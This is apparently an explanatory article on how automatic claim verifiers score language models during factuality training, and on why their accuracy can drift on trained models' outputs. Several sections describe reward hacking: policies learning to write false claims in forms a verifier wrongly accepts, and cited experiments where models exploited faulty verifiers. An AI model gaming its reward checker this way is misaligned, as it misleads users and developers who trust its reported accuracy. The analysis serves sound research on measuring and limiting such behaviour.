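# How claim-verifier accuracy changes on the outputs of models trained for factuality

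## What is a claim verifier, and on whose text is its accuracy checked?

A claim verifier is an automatic system that checks the factual accuracy of a text. It splits the text into separate factual claims, looks up evidence for each one, and labels each claim supported or unsupported. Researchers built these systems to grade the long answers of large language models. These answers often mix true and false statements within a single sentence and are expensive to check by hand. More recently, developers have also used verifiers to score a model's answers during training, so that the model learns to give answers that score well.

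A verifier's published accuracy is usually its rate of agreement with human judges on text written by a particular set of models. Training a model with that verifier shifts the model's writing towards whatever the verifier rewards. There is little direct evidence on whether the published accuracy still holds for the changed text.

### From answer to score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with a language model's biography of the entertainer Ylona Garcia. One sentence about her television work named three shows: *ASAP* (with its initials spelled out), an edition of *Wansapanataym Presents*, and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

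In the first step, claim extraction, a language model breaks that sentence into eight short claims, such as "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". The next step is evidence retrieval. In FActScore, software fetches five passages for each claim from the person's Wikipedia page. A language model then reads the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and gives a verdict. The score is the share of claims the model judges supported.

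Human annotators labeled the claims in the Garcia sentence. They found four supported and two unsupported (her appearances in the second and third shows). They marked the last two claims irrelevant, because whether *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show hardly matters if nothing confirms that she was in it. FActScore's published totals add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so this sentence scores 4/8, or 50%.

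"Supported" does not quite mean "true". Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3.

Three verifiers come up again and again in this literature, and they differ mostly in what they extract and where they look:

- FActScore extracts everything in the text and checks it against Wikipedia.
- SAFE, which followed in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results. As Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, it first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims it classes as irrelevant, and then runs five searches per claim by default.
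- VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*, also uses Google Search, but extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, so it skips advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim serves as its own search query and the verifier reads up to ten results. Contradicted and inconclusive claims both count as unsupported.

### From score to reward

There are two common ways to train on these scores, and they expose the verifier to different text.

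In offline preference training, the verifier does its work before training starts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each question, ran VeriScore on all of them, and kept the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the two lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the policy (the model in training) on those pairs, by minimising

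−log σ( β·log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β·log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

where x is the question, y_c the better answer, y_r the worse one, π the policy's probability for an answer, π_ref the probability under a frozen starting copy, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that sets how closely the policy stays tied to that copy. In words, the policy learns to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to where it began. The verifier never sees what the policy writes afterwards. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that such fixed pairs may represent the current policy less and less well as training goes on.

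Online reinforcement learning scores every new answer as the policy produces it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same question (four, in the work of Chen and colleagues), the verifier scores each one, and training compares each answer with its group:

advantage = reward of this answer − mean reward of the group

Training makes answers that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The verifier therefore keeps scoring text from a policy that its earlier scores have shaped. With DPO, the policy can still drift into text that the verifier scores inaccurately, but it gets no further reward for doing so unless the developers collect new preference pairs.

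GRPO often includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the probabilities the policy gives to words move further from those given by a frozen copy of an earlier model. The penalty limits how much the writing can change, regardless of whether a change makes the text more or less true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, include the penalty in their general objective but switch it off in the settings they list for their reinforcement-learning runs. When they train straight from a pretrained model, they instead use a separate model of human preferences to keep the answers readable.

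The reward itself is usually more than the bare score, since a policy can reach perfect precision by stating one safe fact and stopping. Chen and colleagues use

R = F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·(1 if preferred to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer, and F is the number it labels supported. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail. The third term uses a language model to compare the answer with one from a reference model and pick the better one. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content. The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

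Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, VeriScore marks 30 as supported, and the judge prefers the answer to the reference. With the main settings, R = 30/41 + 0.1 ≈ 0.83. (With λ = 0.01 and a natural logarithm, the detail term would add another 0.03.) If the verifier then mistakenly accepts a false claim it had rejected, F rises to 31 and R to about 0.86. The reward increases by 1/41, just as it would for a true claim, and in a group of four answers, three quarters of that increase goes into the answer's advantage. This example is calculated from the formula, not measured, but it shows why this kind of mistake matters so much in training.

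### Two ways to count the same mistake

A false support is a verdict of "supported" on a false claim. Min and colleagues describe a similar error. Their annotators had marked the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" as unsupported, and Wikipedia calls him a Canadian architect, but a model with access to retrieved passages still accepted the claim. Min and colleagues attribute this to the model's association between the name and the nationality.

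Suppose someone has established whether each claim in the same 40-claim answer is true. The numbers in this example are invented to show how such errors add up.

| | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| False claims | 3 (false supports) | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The false-support rate is the share of false claims that the verifier labels supported, here 3/12, or 25%. The false share of supported claims is the share of the verifier's "supported" labels that are wrong, here 3/30, or 10%. Reported precision, the share of all claims that the verifier labels supported, is 30/40, or 75%, while true precision, the share that are actually true, is 28/40, or 70%.

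These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a later checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved further on in training) writes 36 true claims and 4 false ones, and the verifier accepts 35 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones. The false-support rate has doubled to 50%, while the false share of supported claims has dropped to 2/37, about 5%. Overall agreement with the truth has risen from 90% to 92.5%. Someone who watched only the agreement figure would conclude that the verifier had improved, even though it had become worse at catching false claims.

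Unfortunately, agreement is often the figure reported. On 786 biography claims, Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore agreed with the human majority 70% of the time and SAFE 84%. They attributed FActScore's shortfall mainly to facts missing from the one Wikipedia page it consults, which would make a verifier reject true claims. The 70% therefore gives little idea of how many false claims FActScore accepts.

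### Whose text the validation figures describe

FActScore's human-labelled set consists of biographies of 183 people by three systems: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. None of these systems can have been trained against FActScore, which did not exist yet. The verifier's well-known error rate of below 2% is the gap between its total score and the human total (58.7% against 58.3% for ChatGPT's biographies), and wrong acceptances can cancel wrong rejections in a total. A variant that used ChatGPT as the judge did better on individual claims, but Min and colleagues report that most of its errors were unsupported claims accepted as supported. The best variant also depended on which system had written the biographies. Min and colleagues left the question of how the distribution of generated text affects the verifier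 to future work.

SAFE adds little variety because, according to Song and colleagues, its developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biography data. VeriScore's evaluation covers more kinds of text, with 320 claims from model responses to prompts from eight datasets, including history questions, user conversations and book continuations. But the annotators judged each claim against the search results that VeriScore had retrieved. This tests whether the verifier's judgments of the evidence match people's, not whether the evidence was right. The annotators found only nine claims that the evidence contradicted. Most of the other unsupported claims were inconclusive, and some of those may well have been true, so a false-support rate can't be estimated with any confidence from this sample.

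The verifier that supplies the training reward is often not the one that people checked, largely because of speed. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, too slow to score every answer during training. Chen and colleagues therefore rebuilt it around Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and got the time below five seconds. They sensibly kept the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, partly to show that the trained model had not merely adapted to one verifier. But the two verifiers share a design and a source of evidence, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation, which they considered too expensive. The underlying model can change in evaluation too. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports VeriScore results with GPT-5 in that role.

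Li and colleagues dealt with the same bottleneck by training their own verifier. In their comparison, computing a FActScore reward took 1,056 of the 1,141 seconds in each training step. Their replacement, a "truthfulness reward model", estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up during training. To build its training data, they sampled eight answers per question from the base model, the model from which factuality training starts, and extracted the claims. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then labelled those claims against Wikipedia. The reward model is a claim verifier only in a loose sense, because it relies on retrieval only for its training labels.

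The paper reports accuracy between 82% and 83% on separate test sets of 3,000 cases, one for each of three model sizes. It calls these sets "independently constructed" but does not state who wrote the claims. The training data is also divided by model size, so the test sets probably hold base-model claims as well. The description does not suggest that people labelled them. The test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, whereas on one of the three question sets the labeller marked about 35 of the 14B model's claims as supported for every one it marked as refuted. Accuracy on a balanced test does not carry over to a mixture like that. A companion verifier, which compares answers with a list of known facts, was trained on responses from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and got 73 of 81 English test questions right.

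A more careful developer could have people label a sample of the untrained policy's own answers and pick the verifier that wrongly marks the fewest claims in them as supported. This would be an improvement, because the validation text would match the training text when training starts, but the match would not last. In the main 14B run of Li and colleagues, responses grew from around 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to around 700, and longer answers contain additional claims. The sample would still show accurately how the verifier handles the starting model's answers, but after enough training steps the policy no longer writes answers like those.

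## How can an unchanged verifier become less accurate during training?

A verifier's error rate is an average over the claims it judges. If the policy starts writing different claims, the average can change even though the verifier would still give each claim the same verdict. Verifier drift is such a change in error rates between the base model's text and a later checkpoint's text.

Training can change an unchanged verifier's average accuracy in three ways. It can select claims because the verifier accepts them, change the mix of claim types that the policy writes, or change the share of claims that are true. A real run probably does all three at once. Their consequences differ a good deal, so an invented example helps to distinguish them.

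Suppose the base model writes 100 claims. Some of the false ones fall into a blind spot, a kind of claim or wording on which the verifier accepts false claims unusually often. (What real blind spots look like is a separate question.)

| Kind of claim | Claims | Share labelled supported | Number labelled supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 85% | 51 |
| Ordinary false | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Blind-spot false | 10 | 60% | 6 |
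| Total | 100 | 60% | 60 |

Reported precision is 60%, which happens to equal true precision in this example. The verifier accepts 9 of the 40 false claims, a false-support rate of 22.5%. Those 9 make up 15% of the 60 claims it accepts.

### Selecting whatever the verifier accepts

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, add a multiplier λ that forces the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

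R(y) − β·(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this short proof, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the same formula by rearranging the objective. In the formula, the best policy is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward, and not directly on whether the answer is true.

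Suppose each claim in the example is a complete answer, with reward 1 if the verifier supports it and 0 if not, and β = 0.5. Supported claims are then weighted by exp(2), about 7.4, and unsupported claims by 1. The 60 supported claims have a total weight of about 443, against 40 for the rest, so reported precision rises to 443/483, or 92%. True precision also rises, to 80%, so the policy has improved a lot.

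The false-support rate, however, has risen from 22.5% to 68%. Training has made the false claims that the verifier rejects much rarer, so it accepts most of the remaining false claims. The share of supported claims that are false is still exactly 15%, because true and false supported claims increased by the same factor.

This also limits the true precision that selection can achieve. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy writes only claims that the verifier marks as supported. Reported precision and the false-support rate both reach 100%, while true precision stops at 51/60, or 85%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for resampling without any training. If a model keeps resampling until a test accepts its answer, more attempts cannot reduce the chance that the accepted answer is wrong.

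GRPO, in its common form, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This changes the size of the factor, but every accepted answer to a question still gains the same one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the optimal policy for a 0/1 reward without GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Accepted answers become more likely relative to rejected ones by a factor of roughly exp(1/(β·√(p(1−p)))), where p is the current acceptance rate. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that is about 59 after one fully optimised round. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes from a similar analysis that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers (false positives).

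The constant 15% depends on the verifier giving the same claim the same verdict every time. If it instead draws a new verdict at random each time, with the acceptance rates in the table, no false claim can be relied on to pass, and each claim's expected reward is the average for its type. The same formula, with the same β, then gives true precision of 82%, a false-support rate of 34% and a false share of about 8%. So random errors do less damage here than repeatable ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between errors that are random once the truth of an answer is fixed, which keep a constant false-positive rate throughout training, and errors that depend on the answer's content, for which the rate can change. A verifier that searches a fixed collection and always picks its most probable verdict would be close to the repeatable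 case.

One measurement on factual claims looks like selection. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 when a verifier found no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number counted as correct barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The odds that a claim counted as correct therefore rose about fourfold. But another automatic verifier did the counting, not people, so the published numbers would be the same whether the share of false claims among those counted as correct had stayed the same or doubled.

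### Moving into a blind spot

In the example, selection alone hardly enlarges the blind spot, which contains 10 of every 100 claims before training and about 10 of every 100 afterwards. The blind spot grows only if the policy learns to write more claims of that type.

Suppose a later checkpoint writes 58 true claims, 2 ordinary false ones and 40 false ones in the blind spot. The verifier accepts each type at the same rate as before, so it supports 49.3 + 0.2 + 24 = 73.5 claims on average. Reported precision rises from 60% to 73.5%, while true precision falls from 60% to 58%. The false-support rate is 58%, and the false share of supported claims has more than doubled, to 33%.

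Training can push a policy toward blind-spot claims, even though the verifier accepts true claims more often, because the policy may have no more true claims to offer. If it doesn't know someone's birthplace, it can't easily replace a false birthplace with the right one, but it may be able to state the false one in a form that the verifier accepts more often. In the example, blind-spot claims replace 28 ordinary false claims, gaining 0.5 in expected reward each time, and two true claims, losing 0.25 each time. The net gain of 13.5 accounts for the whole rise in reported precision.

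A strong KL penalty would prevent this shift. The new mix is at a KL distance of at least 0.48 from the old one, so with β = 0.5 the penalty is at least 0.24, which is more than the 0.135 gain in average reward. The shift increases reward net of the penalty only when β is below about 0.28.

| | True precision | Reported precision | Agreement with the truth | False-support rate | False share of supported claims |
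|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 60% | 82% | 22.5% | 15% |
| Selection alone | 80% | 92% | 84% | 68% | 15% |
| Into the blind spot | 58% | 73.5% | 67% | 58% | 33% |

The false-support rate is higher in the case where the model improved. A rise in that rate is therefore not enough to conclude that training did harm, and someone who ranked the two checkpoints by it would pick the worse one. The false share and true precision distinguish the two checkpoints, but measuring either requires knowing which claims are true. Reported precision rises in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

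*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same distinction in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, must correlate with it on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The invented verifier qualifies as a proxy because its verdicts have a correlation of 0.625 with the truth on the base model's claims. If true precision is the true reward, selection alone does not count as reward hacking, but the blind-spot case does, because true precision ends two points below the base model's.

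No study in this literature has shown the blind-spot case on human-checked factual claims, but experiments in other domains support parts of the mechanism. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares how verifiers handle wrong solutions from weaker and stronger models. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to reject, while stronger models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, which verifiers accept more often. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers rejected by one verifier, which works without a reference answer, falls from 68% to 17% as the model writing them gets stronger. Both studies compare different models, though, and a checkpoint from factuality training may not differ from its base model in the same way.

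Egashira and colleagues tracked the verifier's error rate through training. They trained a model to add and subtract decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known, and built faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. One version accepted wrong answers within a set relative distance of the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 during training, although the verifier itself did not change. The model's accuracy still improved, then levelled off below the accuracy achieved with a perfect verifier. Another version accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model trained with it fell to near-zero accuracy.

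Training doesn't always lead the policy to exploit a verifier's blind spot. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers, phrases that were initially rare and associated with worse-than-average answers became rarer still. The harmful phrases were already frequent and associated with bad answers.

Theory that assumes random errors is little help in predicting this decline. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that accuracy improves whenever the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The invented verifier meets this condition both at the start (85% against 22.5%) and in the blind spot (85% against 58%), where its true precision has fallen.

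### A different share of true claims

The reliability of a "supported" label can change even if neither error rate does. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which is about choosing among a model's answers with an imperfect verifier, writes the probability of acceptance as

s = τp + f(1 − p)

where p is the probability that an answer is correct, τ the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Applied to claims, s is reported precision, f is the false-support rate, and the false share of supported claims is f(1 − p)/s.

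The share of accepted claims that are false can change even if τ stays at 85% and f at 22.5%, as on the base model's text. If the share of true claims drops from 60% to 40%, perhaps because a reward for detail leads the policy to add details it can't produce reliably, the false share of accepted claims rises from 15% to 28%. If the share of true claims instead rises to 80%, the false share falls to about 6%. Neither change is verifier drift in the strict sense, since the error rates are fixed. A reader who relies on the labels would still notice the difference, but overall agreement with the truth would barely change, from 82% to 80.5% in the first case and 83.5% in the second.

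This explains why the false share stays at 15% under selection. The increase in true claims alone would have cut it to about 6%, but the higher false-support rate raised it back to 15%. The two effects cancel exactly when the reward is 0/1 and the verdicts are fixed, but there is no reason to expect this in a real run.

### What the idealisation leaves out

Real answers contain many claims, but the reward is given for the whole answer. If an answer has n independent claims and the reward is its reported precision, each supported claim contributes only 1/n, and its factor shrinks from exp(1/β) to exp(1/(nβ)). With 40 claims and β = 0.5, the factor is 1.05 instead of 7.4, and restoring it to 7.4 would require a β of 0.0125. The β below which moving into the blind spot benefits the policy also falls, from 0.28 to about 0.007. This is still above the values Chen, Asai and colleagues used, 0.001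 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The comparison is rough because their reward is all-or-nothing and GRPO rescales it, but it gives no reason to think that penalties of that size would keep a policy out of a blind spot.

An all-or-nothing reward also gives the policy a reason to write less, because each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. In one comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers at a β of 0.001, and that a β of 0.003 prevented this.

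The formula also applies to each question separately, so the false share of supported answers stays constant within a question, but the share pooled over all questions may change. If the verifier accepted few answers to a hard question, many of them wrongly, that question contributes little to the pool before training and much more afterwards. There is some reason to expect such questions, since *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that false positives in mathematics become more common as problems get harder.

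I think generalisation between claims matters more than any of these refinements suggests. The formula adjusts each answer's probability independently, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so rewarding one claim also makes similar claims more likely.

In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models rewarded for the word "python" began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise unchanged solutions. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the front and mostly kept their reasoning correct. Generalisation like that in the "python" case could take a policy from making a few blind-spot claims by luck to making 40 in every 100.

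Finally, training stops before the policy reaches the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that an unfinished policy falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). Because this shortfall doesn't determine how the policy differs from the optimum, two checkpoints with the same shortfall can have different false shares, depending on which supported claims the policy learned to write first.

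### Covariate shift in reward models

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a predictor change in frequency while the right output for each input stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this idea to reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers.

Developers usually fit a reward model to answers from the starting policy. Call its parameters θ°, the best fit on that policy's text, and let θ* be the best fit on the text of a later policy πⁱ. By definition, the loss L on the later text satisfies

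L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

and equality typically holds only at the first training step. More data from the starting policy doesn't close the gap. The argument does require that the reward model be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement everywhere. A model that was right about every answer would stay right however the answers changed.

Ackermann and colleagues observed this loss of accuracy in a two-dimensional toy problem. The reward model ranked the initial policy's samples well but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose before it fell. To correct this, they refit the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, this method produced summaries that were preferred to a reference 73.6% of the time,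 compared with 62.9% for standard training.

That result is weaker support for the covariate-shift explanation than it looks. The judgments came from a larger reward model rather than from people. The method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to a more recent policy, and in a single-run comparison that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The language-model experiments also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which leaves most of them close to one.

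The truthfulness reward model of Li and colleagues is the nearest equivalent in factuality training because it was trained on claims from the base model. Most claim verifiers are not fitted to the policy's text, but the same inequality applies when developers choose a verifier for its low error rate on the base model's claims.

In the blind-spot case, the change in the mix of claim types explains the whole shift. Reweighting the verifier's acceptance rates on the base model's false claims (10% and 60%) by the new mix gives the correct false-support rate of 58%. Under selection, the same calculation gives 35%, but the true rate is 68%, because selection also raises the acceptance rate within each type. For example, the verifier accepts 45% of the trained policy's ordinary false claims, up from 10%. Estimates for a trained policy that use the base model's error rates per claim type will miss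 this increase within types.

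## What do human checks of factuality-trained models show?

The direct way to measure a verifier's accuracy on a trained model's outputs is to have people check that model's claims, which is slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports, citing Min and colleagues, that a professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes to check one biography and that labeling 505 biographies costs about $2,000.

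The three checks described here are small, and none gives a verifier's false-support rate separately for a model before and after training, which is the comparison that would reveal verifier drift. They do put some limits on that drift.

### Human ratings before and after tuning on FActScore

Tian and colleagues wanted Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, to make fewer errors in biographies and in answers to medical questions. They chose 355 well-known people (296 for training, 59 for testing) and sampled ten short biographies of each. For medicine, they chose 200 common conditions (150 for training, 50 for testing), with six questions per condition and six answers per question.

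FActScore then rated the answers, using GPT-3.5 to extract claims and a small model trained for fact-checking to judge them. Whenever two answers to the same question had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer in a DPO pair. Training on these pairs produced FactTune-FS. The training started from the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model, which had learned to imitate all the sampled answers.

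Tian and colleagues also used FActScore to grade the finished models. By this measure, wrong claims per biography fell from 12.2 to 3.8, while correct ones rose slightly, from 13.8 to 14.8. Because they had chosen the training pairs with the same system, they also hired raters through Prolific, an online service that recruits study participants. Each rater saw the prompt, the answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check the answer against, and counted the total facts and the incorrect ones.

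| | SFT model | FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human raters | 0.582 | 0.846 | 0.264 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 | 0.252 |
| Medical questions, human raters | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.176 |
| Medical questions, FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 | 0.272 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the improvements do not come from exploiting their evaluation protocol. The biography results support this, because the gain in human ratings was slightly larger than the gain in FActScore. On medical questions, the FActScore gain was about 1.5 times the gain in human ratings. The tuned model is still clearly better on these questions, so the paper's more cautious claim, that the models do not suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization", holds for both tasks. But FActScore alone would overestimate how much training improved the medical answers.

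The gap between the two accuracies also limits how many false claims FActScore can have accepted. If s is reported precision, p is the human-rated accuracy, and the raters are right, then

s − p = (false supports − true claims rejected) / all claims

For the tuned model's biographies, the gap is 0.921 − 0.846 = 0.075, so at least 7.5% of all claims were false claims that FActScore accepted. Since 15.4% of all claims were false, FActScore accepted at least 0.075/0.154, or 49%, of the tuned model's false claims. The same calculation for the SFT model gives a minimum of 21%.

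Selection would raise the minimum, but a higher minimum doesn't prove that the false-support rate rose, since the rate could have been anywhere up to 100% in both models. The false share of supported claims can be bounded more tightly. It was at least 0.087/0.669, or 13%, before tuning, and at most 0.154/0.921, or 17%, afterwards, which is the value if FActScore accepted every false claim. On these numbers, the share rose by at most four percentage points and may have fallen substantially. So in the FactTune biographies, the policy probably didn't shift on a large scale towards false claims that FActScore accepts.

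The results for the medical answers are harder to interpret because FActScore was stricter than the raters both before and after tuning. It must have rejected at least 19% of the true claims before tuning and at least 4% afterwards. If the tuned model stated its true claims in a form closer to the Wikipedia article, FActScore would wrongly reject fewer of them and overstate the gain, even if it accepted no more false claims. Accepting more false claims would also inflate the gain, and only this would be a problem for someone relying on the "supported" labels. The four averages cannot separate these two explanations.

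All of these bounds assume that the raters and GPT-3.5 divided the answers into facts in the same way. The raters did their own counting rather than re-annotating the verifier's claims, so they checked only the total score. One advantage is that a false statement the claim extractor missed would still count against the model.

The paper's main results also differ from its comparison with human raters. In the main results, the same two models have FActScores of 0.568 and 0.812 on biographies, about 0.1 lower than in the human comparison. On medical questions they score 0.630 and 0.707, a gain of only 0.077. The SFT model's medical score is higher here than in the human comparison (0.534), even though the main medical score counts only relevant correct facts, a filter that can only lower scores. The most likely explanation is that the raters saw a different and smaller set of answers. The main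 text doesn't give the number of answers they rated or a margin of error.

The medical result therefore depends on which table is used. The human-measured gain is 0.176, and FActScore overstates it by about 0.10 in the comparison table and understates it by about 0.10 in the main results.

As further evidence, Tian and colleagues report that GPT-4's error counts correlate strongly with FActScore's. But the correlation is between averages, and a verifier that became more lenient towards tuned models in general could still rank models correctly. GPT-4 might also make some of the same mistakes as the smaller model.

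FactTune is a fairly mild test, since its training was offline. The raters also checked claims against the same Wikipedia article as the verifier. They could catch a misreading of the article, but a false claim in the article itself would have passed both checks.

### Agreement when a verifier steers the writing

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses VeriScore to guide a model while it writes, without training it. The system, EWE, pauses Llama-3.1-70B at intervals and passes the newest sentence to a fact-checker built from VeriScore's claim extractor and verifier. If a claim in the sentence fails, EWE deletes the sentence, adds the correcting evidence to a memory the model can consult, and has the model rewrite the sentence.

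EWE rewrites a sentence after the verifier rejects it, which is a form of selection, so its text should contain a higher proportion of claims that VeriScore accepts. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn new habits from one answer to the next. The experiment is therefore relevant to selection, but not to whether a model learns during training to make errors that the verifier misses.

EWE scores higher on VeriScore than the same model with ten retrieved passages placed before the prompt. The gain in F1, which combines precision with a measure of how many supported claims an answer contains, ranges from 0.9 points on one set of prompts to 5.9 on biographies. To test whether VeriScore still matched human judgments on text it had helped to shape, Chen, Li and colleagues drew 100 samples from each system and recruited six annotators, who classified sentences as factual, nonfactual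 or "unable to decide". Because the annotators could search the web when unsure, their labels are closer to judgments of truth than labels based on a fixed set of passages.

The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for the retrieval baseline and 0.65 for EWE. Since agreement had not fallen, Chen, Li and colleagues concluded that the higher VeriScore results reflected a real improvement in factuality.

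The sample is too small for that much confidence, and the paper acknowledges that its evaluation was small. The annotators produced 120 labels, but 25 were "unable to decide", which leaves 95 across both systems. If these divide evenly and chance agreement is 50%, each kappa is based on about 47 sentences, and the difference between 0.61 and 0.65 is about one sentence. A rough 95% interval for the change in kappa then runs from a fall of 0.27 to a rise of 0.35.

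Kappa can also stay the same while false supports become more common. In an invented example, a verifier checks 48 sentences, 24 factual and 24 not. If it accepts 4 of the nonfactual sentences and rejects 4 of the factual ones, kappa is 0.67. If it instead accepts 8 nonfactual sentences and rejects no factual ones, kappa is still 0.67, but the false-support rate doubles from 17% to 33%. Text that a verifier has filtered should show roughly the second pattern.

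Chen, Li and colleagues sorted sentences by the number of nonfactual claims that VeriScore found in them and drew equally from each group, which makes such a change harder to see. The false supports that survived the filter would be most concentrated in sentences with no flagged claims, and those sentences are only part of an already small sample. The result is evidence against a collapse in agreement, but a moderate rise in false supports would have been very hard to detect.

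### An audit of five training methods

Amatya and colleagues made the most detailed check of individual verdicts. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods and labelled claims from all five resulting models. Three of the methods take their main training signal from a claim verifier, and only one uses VeriScore, the verifier being audited.

| Method | Type of training | Where the training signal comes from |
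|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | FActScore-style checks of sampled answers |
| FactAlign | KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad | SAFE |
| KnowRL | GRPO | Graded short answers, with some credit for facts in the reasoning |
| FactGRPO | Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | VeriScore |
| FAITH | PPO, an older online method | A learned reward model and an estimate of what the model knows |

FactGRPO is their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who reported no human validation of their own.

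The audit covers 300 claims, 50 from each of the six variants (the base model and the five trained ones). Two hundred come from biographies and 100 from answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. Amatya and colleagues tried to balance the sample between VeriScore's two verdicts and between relevant and irrelevant claims, and took at most one claim from each response.

Two authors labelled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim they saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. They could choose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell from evidence". To count as supported, a claim needed evidence for every part, including names and dates, and evidence about a namesake didn't count. Both judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

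The annotators agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases (κ = 0.50), with "cannot tell" counted as unsupported. Of the 203 claims on which they agreed, they confirmed 97% of those VeriScore had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. Amatya and colleagues infer that VeriScore's precision figures are, if anything, too low.

VeriScore's verdicts matched the consensus on 171 of the 203 claims. Based on the published percentages, it accepted about 122 claims, three or four of them wrongly, and rejected about 81, about 28 of them wrongly. So about 3% of the claims it accepted were false, if "false" means that the retrieved evidence doesn't support the claim.

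That 3% excludes accepted claims that have no consensus label because the annotators disagreed, left a label blank or did not regard the item as a claim. About 150 of the 300 claims had a "supported" verdict, so roughly 28 accepted claims are excluded. If all 28 were false supports, the share would be about 21%. The true share is presumably much closer to 3%, but "97% confirmed" understates the uncertainty.

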